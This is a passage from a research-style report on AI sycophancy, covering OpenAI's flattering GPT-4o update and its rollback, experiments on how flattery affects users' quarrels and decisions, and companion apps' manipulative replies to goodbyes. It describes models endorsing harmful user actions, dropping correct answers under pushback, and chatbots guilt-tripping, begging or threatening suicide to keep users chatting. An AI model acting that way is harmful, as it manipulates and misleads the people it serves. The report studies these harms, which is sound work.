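Staff also chatted with the model, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". By OpenAI's account, some testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the *Times* that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told the paper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's own staff had identified the specific problem.

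OpenAI launched the update anyway because test users liked it, and finished releasing it on April 25. Users quickly complained of absurd praise. ChatGPT told one of them that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, including that the model fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

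### What approval could not reveal

OpenAI's two explanations give slightly different causes. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second attributed the shift toward sycophancy to several changes and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified it. Neither compares HH with the same model trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

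The A/B test failed because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, then used the test to check whether users liked it. A food firm would have the same problem if it tuned a soup on one panel of tasters and checked it with another, since the second panel wouldn't detect a rise in blood pressure either. The only check that worked was having staff chat with the model, but OpenAI gave their views less weight because they had only impressions to offer.

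OpenAI withdrew the update because of public complaints, which gives the market view some support. But it acted within three days of the full release, probably too soon for lost subscribers to have forced the decision. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and most of the others may not have minded.

The rollback didn't remove the flattery either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from March, to keep its gains in math, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The outcry led OpenAI to withdraw the most extreme version, but the default model for hundreds of millions of people still flattered users, though less.

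Carelessness fits the evidence better than an intent to make ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's written rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and the company probably would not have withdrawn HH so fast if it had wanted flattery. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, three years after Anthropic developed one in 2022, and it overrode the staff who were worried.

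### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI made many commitments in the two posts. Some are easy to check, but checking others requires records that only the company has.

| Commitment, spring 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Kept for GPT-5, whose system card reported scores |
| Block launches over behavior problems, even if A/B tests look good | Depends on internal records of launch decisions |
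| Give hands-on testing by staff more weight | Depends on the same records |
| Heavily weight long-term satisfaction when using feedback | OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback, but gave no figures |
| Offer several default personalities | Kept by November 2025, with choices such as "candid" and "friendly" |
| Let users opt in to an early "alpha" test | Promised only for "some cases", so hard to break |
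| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Unclear across the many updates since |
| Seek "democratic" feedback on default behavior | OpenAI said only that it was exploring this |

The best evidence that OpenAI kept its promise is the GPT-5 system card, the safety report published with that model in August 2025. On OpenAI's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, much like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. OpenAI designed the test and graded the answers, but the drop is large and fits what users noticed.

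OpenAI also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. It could check how many people leave when they see a reminder, which is the test for impulsive use that Kleinberg and colleagues suggested.

The promise to block launches matters most because OpenAI failed to block the April update. In December 2025, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its release. This shows that competition could still lead executives to override requests for delay, though it doesn't amount to a broken promise, since nothing suggests that those employees were worried about sycophancy.

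### Return visits as a target

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial inside the company, where researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations and asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI.

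OpenAI had also trained on user preferences well before it added the thumbs reward. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a method the company called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote for one of two answers. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

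The method also raised engagement. An anonymous person who worked on the model told the *Journal* that the increase in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". This is one person's description and not a published figure, but it links the two kinds of tuning, since OpenAI trained the model on which answers people liked and more of them came back.

Pressure to increase use continued after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December, Altman announced a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", as Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. OpenAI replied that it had adjusted training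 to stop user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and safety testing. It also said that changes to GPT-5 in October had led to 65% fewer responses that broke its mental-health guidelines.

The two investigations rely heavily on anonymous employees, some of whom may have had grievances, but they agree on the main facts. OpenAI tracked return visits, set targets for daily users, trained on user preferences and released a version that did well on all of these. The claim that OpenAI shaped ChatGPT's personality to meet its targets is an inference. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. The paper lends the inference some support, but it is a planning document about competitors and does not set a training target.

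A target can shape a model's personality without being used in training, if the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a company tests five versions that differ at random in how much they flatter, and releases the one with the highest return rate. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery and return rate have a correlation of 0.3, the winner will on average be 0.3 × 1.16, or about 0.35, standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. After five such updates, each built on the last winner, flattery would have risen by about 1.7 standard deviations without anyone asking for it.

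The correlation is invented, and OpenAI also screened its candidates for intelligence and safety. But the example would explain why the March version was already sycophantic. The example also shows how a company can truthfully deny training for engagement even though engagement affects how its assistant behaves.

OpenAI could settle much of this with records that it probably has:

- the return rates of every version in the April A/B test, alongside sycophancy scores for the same versions
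- the written rules for choosing a winner, including how much return visits counted against staff objections
- the changes to warmth or tone that teams proposed in order to meet the 5% goal, and which of them OpenAI released
- whether managers' bonuses or promotions depended on daily users
- return rates for heavy users and people in distress, separately from everyone else

The case that engagement drove the flattery would be much weaker if users returned no more often to the more flattering candidate models. If users did return more often, and OpenAI repeatedly chose those models over objections from its own staff, the flattery would be hard to call an accident.

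### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025 after its first attempt to replace the model. When Altman took questions online that October, those about GPT-4o far outnumbered all others. He said the model was harming some users but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. Three months later, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

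OpenAI (2026) gave the practical reason that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished in the Greek newspaper To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that another reason was that the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. OpenAI left this reason out of its announcement.

Users attached to GPT-4o protested its withdrawal, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". One man told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide, while families were suing OpenAI over deaths they blamed on the same model. Some users built their own substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI withdrew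 the model only from ChatGPT and kept it available to developers.

The 0.1% figure makes the attachment look rarer than it was. Only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even so, most paying customers evidently didn't want the old model badly enough to select it.

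This small group still influenced the models everyone else got. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth and sycophancy are different, but experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer can also make it more sycophantic. People who welcomed a less flattering assistant had no reason to start a petition, so OpenAI was less likely to hear from them.

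ChatGPT's growth also slowed after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip*, by Palazzolo and Drew, reports that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users, short of the billion that OpenAI's leaders had hoped for by the end of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that the company was struggling with subscribers who canceled. The slowdown is very weak evidence that removing flattery drives customers away, because Google had released a popular image generator and a strong new model in the same months, and Anthropic was winning over programmers and businesses.

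### How assistants make money

OpenAI's four main sources of revenue are consumer subscriptions, business contracts, usage-based fees from developers, and advertising. Its number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August 2026 to more than 100,000 that fall, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

How much OpenAI gains from a longer chat depends on how it charges for ads. Advertisers can pay per view or per click. OpenAI earns more from longer chats when advertisers pay per view, but when they pay per click, it earns money when a user visits a shop, which could happen after a very short chat.

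A leaked sales document from March 2026 listed a thousand ad views for as little as $15, a quarter of the launch price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. At that price, a $20 monthly subscription brings in as much as about 1,300 ad views. OpenAI would have to prolong a great many chats to make up for one canceled subscription, so it has a much stronger reason to keep subscribers coming back than to make conversations longer.

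Anthropic gets its revenue from business contracts and paid subscriptions, and has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would create an incentive to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return. It gives the example of a user who can't sleep, where an assistant with ads would look for the cause but would also have reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic was advertising against ChatGPT at the time, and said it might revisit the decision. It still needs subscribers to renew, so going without ads weakens the incentive to build attachment but doesn't remove it.

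Like OpenAI, Anthropic says that a short conversation can be the most useful. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) said that, of OpenAI's promises about ads, the pledge not to optimize for time spent would be the hardest to keep. The pledge would not have stopped the April update even if OpenAI had followed it, because it covers only time spent and HH did well on return visits. Anthropic lists return visits among the measures that may conflict with being helpful, while OpenAI treats them as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

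Other large companies rely more on advertising. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from ads, and Microsoft was putting ads in its Copilot assistant before OpenAI began showing them, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out. Google, which also makes most of its money from ads, sells subscriptions to Gemini.

A company can do well without advertising to the people who use its assistant. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to *TIME* figures cited in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). By then, OpenAI had also turned toward coding and business customers. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) noted that OpenAI's consumer products had been unprofitable and had brought lawsuits. Businesses that pay for working code have little use for flattery, but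 their payments give a company no direct reason to be more candid with someone who asks for advice about their marriage.

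## What people prefer and decide after a single conversation

AI companies rarely publish the A/B tests that would show how flattery affects their users, so the best public evidence comes from academic experiments. Three sets of experiments from 2026 seem to contradict one another, mostly because they compared the assistants with different things. In the first, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering assistant became less willing to apologize, and they liked that assistant more than a critical one. In the second, a flattering assistant improved people's decisions, and people liked it slightly less when it flattered them more. In the third, people rated a candid assistant poorly, but they rated an extra-flattering one no higher than the default.

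### How often assistants side with the user

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts ranged from everyday requests for advice to plans to lie or forge a signature. An AI grader checked whether each answer explicitly endorsed the action, explicitly rejected it or did neither.

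The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though this figure seems to mean percentage points. On the everyday requests, people endorsed 39% of the actions and the average gap was 48 points, so the models endorsed about 87%.

The models' endorsement rates count only answers that took an explicit side, and most did not. The median model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 everyday requests and on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful behavior. The average endorsement rate on the harmful statements was 47%, so roughly one in ten of all answers to these statements explicitly endorsed something harmful.

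The third test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where readers had voted against the poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One person had hung their trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The Decoder reports that the top-voted comment said they should have taken the trash home because there were no cans. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

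Strangers on Reddit may not be the right comparison. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned it in a letter to *Science*, which published the study, arguing that people also flatter one another (the exchange is quoted in the Simanaitis Says blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Cheng and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human baseline is ideal, but said the result also held with paid crowdworkers. They did not compare the models with people's friends, who might well take their side more often. But many people ask an assistant because they want an outside view, and for them the comparison with strangers is fair.

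### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The flattering version of that AI endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do.

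| Difference between flattering and disapproving advice | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to how people use assistants. There, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproving advice.

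People nevertheless preferred the flattering advice. They rated its quality 9% to 15% higher and trusted it more. They also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher, both in the live chat and in the imagined conflict where the tone of the advice varied.

Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor being told that a person had written the advice changed how much it influenced people, although they trusted the supposed human more. The advice had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective. Flattery can pass for objectivity, perhaps because the models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language (Stanford University, 2026). When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine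 desire to understand the relationship.

These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference arose because endorsement made people more stubborn and how much because disapproval made them more willing to apologize.

In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, in which case the disapproving AI could have pushed them toward an apology they didn't owe. The imagined conflicts mostly avoid this problem, but Cheng and colleagues chose ones where GPT-4o had sided with someone who readers thought was wrong, so the results show what happens when an assistant makes that mistake, not what happens in a typical conversation.

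### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann compared talking to an assistant with not talking to one. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each, drawn from 30 that other researchers had compiled. Participants divided money with a stranger, chose investments, estimated a tax bill or rated a government policy, often with a bonus at stake.

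Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning, such as toward giving the stranger a little or a lot. Some then decided without a chat, while others first talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary assistant or one given an extra instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. The obvious worry is that such advice would push people further in the direction they already favored, so Conlon and Schwardmann measured

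polarization = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

where "up" means toward the higher option, such as giving more. Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). After talking to the ordinary assistant, people leaning up chose 0.113 lower and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher. The gap therefore shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth. Choices moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks.

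With the more flattering assistant, 77% of considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.033, which could be due to chance. So flattery pushed people toward what they already favored, but at ordinary levels of flattery, the assistant's useful information had a larger effect.

People who want different things from their savings should make different choices, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement. But seven of the tasks had correct answers, and on those the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more flattering version made people more certain of their answers and seemed to reduce errors less, which is close to what critics fear, though the difference in errors was not always statistically clear.

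Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. About 82% expected a sycophantic assistant to push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the assistant would bring choices together and that more flattery would weaken this effect. These predictions make it hard to argue that nobody would have expected flattery to matter in the experiment's tasks.

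People who named flattery as a downside of AI responded to the assistant much as everyone else did, which suggests that knowing about flattery is not enough for users to discount it. More encouragingly, people who used AI at least weekly showed a larger reduction in polarization than those who used it less.

### Whether people want more flattery

After each chat, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. Conlon and Schwardmann acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of people, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On five-point scales, participants rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

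These differences are tiny, but they are the opposite of what a company would want if it hoped to gain users by flattering them more. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 increased approval much more, raising usefulness by 0.18 points, enjoyment by 0.12 points, and the likelihood of wanting the same assistant again by 5.6 percentage points.

To see whether the ordinary assistant was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages for the 30 tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. About 65% were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and all were less one-sided than the more flattering version. One-sidedness did not clearly rise after 2024. Even if the slight rise in the data is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as one-sided as the more flattering version.

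This is good evidence against a race toward more flattery, at least for decisions of this kind. But it covers only first replies to messages about mostly economic choices, and every model received the experiment's instructions. A consumer app that remembers its user could behave quite differently in a conversation about the user's marriage.

Naveed and Fain tested a much wider range of flattery with their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often each version accepted a user's assumptions without question, how often its final answer was right after repeated pushback, and how satisfied people were after discussing policy with it. The satisfaction figures are differences from the default on a five-point scale, based on the study's adjusted comparisons.

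| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Right after pushback | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 20% | 81.9% | −0.64 |
| Default | 50% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Mildly flattering | 59% | 44.7% | −0.17 |
| Strongly flattering | 72% | 8.7% | −0.12 |

All four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test when their answers weren't challenged, so the instructions had not made the model less knowledgeable. When challenged, the strongly flattering version changed nearly all its correct answers, yet people were about as satisfied with it as with the default. The differences in satisfaction between the default and the two flattering versions were no larger than chance could explain.

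Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions in automated tests, while the participants discussed policy questions that had no correct answer. The results therefore don't prove that users tolerate wrong answers. Someone who relied on the strongly flattering version for facts might have quickly become dissatisfied.

The accuracy-first version was rated lower and had little visible benefit. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% for the default. This loss of confidence could be healthy or merely unpleasant. In the email-writing study, people who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were no better. Both emails were simple complaints, though,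 and candid feedback might help more with harder writing.

It is also unclear what people disliked about the accuracy-first version. It was instructed to correct errors directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of disagreement and tone. A version that disagreed just as often but sounded kinder might have closed much of the gap in ratings.

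### Why the results differ

| | Compared with | Subject | Range of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that disapproved | Quarrels | From disapproval to about the current level |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI, and a more flattering AI | Mostly economic choices | From about the current level to well above it |
| Naveed and Fain | The unmodified model | Policy questions and emails | From well below the default to far above it |

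The choice of comparison alone could reverse a study's result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's willingness to make amends after a quarrel averages 4.0 out of 7 with no advice, 4.2 after talking to a typical assistant and 4.7 after talking to one that tells them they were wrong. The typical assistant would lower willingness by 0.5 compared with the other assistant, but raise it by 0.2 compared with no advice. Both results would be correct, but the first is more useful to a company choosing between two versions, and the second to a person deciding whether to ask an assistant at all.

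The choice of comparison may matter for quarrels too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which Cheng also co-wrote, reports a test of 1,099 people who discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, people in the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those in the neutral group. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologize, so this doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, but it suggests that the disapproving replies may have produced a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

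In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues tested 3,285 people and found that short chats with sycophantic AI made their political views more extreme and more certain, while chats with disagreeable AI did the opposite. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the same study found no effect from standard models.

The subject of the conversation probably matters as well. An explanation of how tax brackets work is helpful even if the assistant flatters the user in the same reply. In a quarrel, the most useful missing information is often the other person's side, and the assistant has heard only the user's. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

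Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral tasks and the rest, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But giving away part of three dollars is a mild moral test, and nobody had accused the participants of anything. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved. They also cite Batista and Griffiths (2026), *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, as evidence that AI can strengthen confirmation bias even on objective problems, such as discovering a hidden rule, where people make progress by looking for evidence against their own guess.

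The studies agree that one-sided content influences people more than a flattering tone does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting considerations was the best predictor of how much an assistant polarized choices, and flattering language was the weakest. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation drove their enjoyment. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no difference to people's judgments of a conflict. If that pattern holds, a company could keep much of what users enjoy while presenting both sides of a question. This might be hard in practice, because training models to be warmer has also made them less accurate.

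### Whether assistants are already at the bliss point

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point" for validation. If so, approval should fall when an assistant is much more critical than today's models or extremely flattering, but change little when it is only slightly more flattering.

All three sets of experiments fit the first two predictions. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred current levels of endorsement to disapproval, and Naveed and Fain found that people preferred the default version to the accuracy-first one. Going above the current level made almost no difference in the two studies that tested it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also found only a modest preference for the more agreeable of two answers in existing preference data.

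Naveed and Fain's results allow a rough estimate of where the peak is. Let x be how much more often a version accepts users' assumptions than the default does, in percentage points. The curve that passes through the accuracy-first, default and strongly flattering versions is

change in satisfaction = 0.0053x − 0.00053x²

The curve peaks at x = 5, where satisfaction is only 0.01 points higher than at the default. The curve doesn't use data from the mildly flattering version, so that version can be used to check it. The curve predicts that this version would score 0.01 above the default, but it actually scored 0.17 below. With about 50 people per version, a miss of that size could easily be chance. If flattery is instead measured by how often the model agreed with users' stated opinions in one test, the peak is at about 78% agreement, compared with 72% for the default, so the result doesn't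 depend much on the measure.

These results would also fit a plateau, where approval levels off without falling. Yu and Rau (2026) tested this more directly in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. About 1,000 people rated replies to descriptions of conflicts, at five levels of validation that ran from criticism to glorifying the user. Trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as validation increased, which supports a peak. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a similar peak over several weeks for a related trait, how much an assistant tries to build a relationship.

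The experiment in which most people picked a sycophantic AI over a neutral and a challenging one is harder to place on the curve, because the researchers had removed validating language from the neutral version and did not offer an unmodified model. The result shows that people prefer an AI that validates them to one that doesn't, as the curve also predicts, but it doesn't show that they want more validation than they already get.

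### What a peak would mean for companies

If assistants are near the level of flattery that users like best, companies have little to gain from making them more flattering. That weakens the prediction that competition will keep increasing flattery. But as in the toy model, that level may still be bad for users.

There is some evidence that an assistant depolarizes people more when it offers less support for their existing views. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, each extra percentage point of supporting considerations weakened the assistant's depolarizing effect by about 0.011 standard deviations. Extrapolating to an assistant that raised equal numbers of considerations on each side gives an effect of about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary version, but they did not test a balanced assistant. The estimate is consistent with the results on quarrels, where less endorsement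 made people more willing to apologize.

The curve also suggests that a small reduction in flattery would lower satisfaction only slightly. Going from the default to the accuracy-first version lowered satisfaction by 0.64 points. By the formula above, going halfway would lower it by about 0.20 points, and going a quarter of the way by about 0.07. A company that fears losing users has good reason to avoid a blunt assistant but little reason to avoid a slightly more candid one. None of these studies tested a small step down from the default, so this estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

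On the other side of the peak, users' ratings give companies little warning. A company that chose new versions by return visits could end up with an assistant as sycophantic as the strongly flattering one before ratings showed a problem.

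## Emotional appeals in companion apps and the effects of weeks of use

Some companion apps send pleading messages when people try to leave, and these messages keep them chatting, at least for another minute or two. This is the most direct evidence that chatbots use emotional manipulation to increase engagement. It is much less clear whether weeks or months with a flattering or affectionate chatbot leave people worse off. Randomized trials lasting a few weeks have mostly found small average effects, but the trials had too few participants and were too short to detect rare or slow harm.

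### What companion apps say to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited the companion apps PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, the last of which focuses on well-being. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before saying something like "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

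Manipulative replies made up 59% of replies to goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish gave none. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%. Users would see manipulative replies in a smaller share of their conversations, because they often leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real chats, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye, though the share was higher in long conversations.

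De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

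| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
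| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

(The sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had said nothing, made up 3% and was not part of the experiments.)

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after a hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt had no detectable effect. In 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back, which the researchers read, about 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Much of the extra engagement was therefore people trying to finish saying goodbye, but a company that counts messages would record it as a success.

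These results don't fit well with the view that users leave when they are manipulated. People said they would quit over the crude tactics, such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" But they were no more likely to say they would quit over the hint, which kept them longest, than over a neutral reply.

Appeals can become much more extreme in long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat logs. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online forums and public posts about such relationships, so the study can't show how common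 this behavior is. Guilt might well influence users more after a year with a companion than after 15 minutes with Jessie.

### Deliberate design or a trained habit

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether companion apps' manipulative replies to users' goodbyes come from optimizing for engagement, from developers' instructions or from fine-tuning. Flourish shows only that a companion app can operate without them.

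Training for engagement could produce these emotional appeals without anyone intending it. If a company rewards replies that get another message, as Irvine and colleagues did at Chai, a reply that provokes an angry "You can't stop me" counts as a success. However, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that manipulated users at all. Its system may have changed between 2023 and the audit, but the low rate is still some evidence against the simplest version of the theory.

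The mix of tactics also doesn't look like the result of optimization. If companies had tested different goodbyes and kept the ones that held people longest, hints should have been the most common tactic. But they made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, less than half the share of complaints about leaving too soon.

The models may also have picked up the behavior from fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend may grab the user's arm because possessive boyfriends in stories do. Chai fine-tuned its 2023 model on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. This explanation fits Replika less well, because the app offers a single supportive companion rather than a cast of characters.

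A habit that companies had little reason to remove fits the evidence at least as well as a deliberate script does. The companies' instructions to their models, and the results of any A/B tests on goodbyes, would help settle which explanation is right.

### Three weeks of flattery

The goodbye experiments measured a few minutes of behavior. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, from May 2026, looked at what flattery does to people's relationships. It reports five main studies with 3,075 people in total, including the one in which most people picked a sycophantic AI over two alternatives. The other four were:

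| People | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | Support people want from someone close or from an AI | They wanted more care and validation from someone close |
| 391 | One chat with a sycophantic or neutral AI | The sycophantic AI gave more care and validation, but no more information |
| 592 | One chat with a sycophantic or neutral AI | After flattery, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them |
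| 1,364 | Three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none | After flattery, people were slightly less satisfied with their social lives |

In the three-week study, people in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. Those with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. This is a small effect. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic AI group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if sycophancy made no difference.

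The flattered group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but became nearly as inclined to ask their AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also felt almost as understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and that feeling statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Perhaps people who get used to being understood instantly find friendships harder work.

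The people who were flattered also felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful than the other groups did. Outside the conversations, though, they felt no more understood by other people and showed no more intellectual humility.

The experiment may exaggerate the effects of ordinary assistants. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so that flattery could do damage, and the neutral AI gave less validation than an unmodified model would. The study is good evidence that flattery is slightly worse for people's social satisfaction than neutrality. It can't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than none, because the satisfaction scores came from weekly surveys and the group with no AI filled in only the first and last surveys.

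### Chatbots that try to build a relationship

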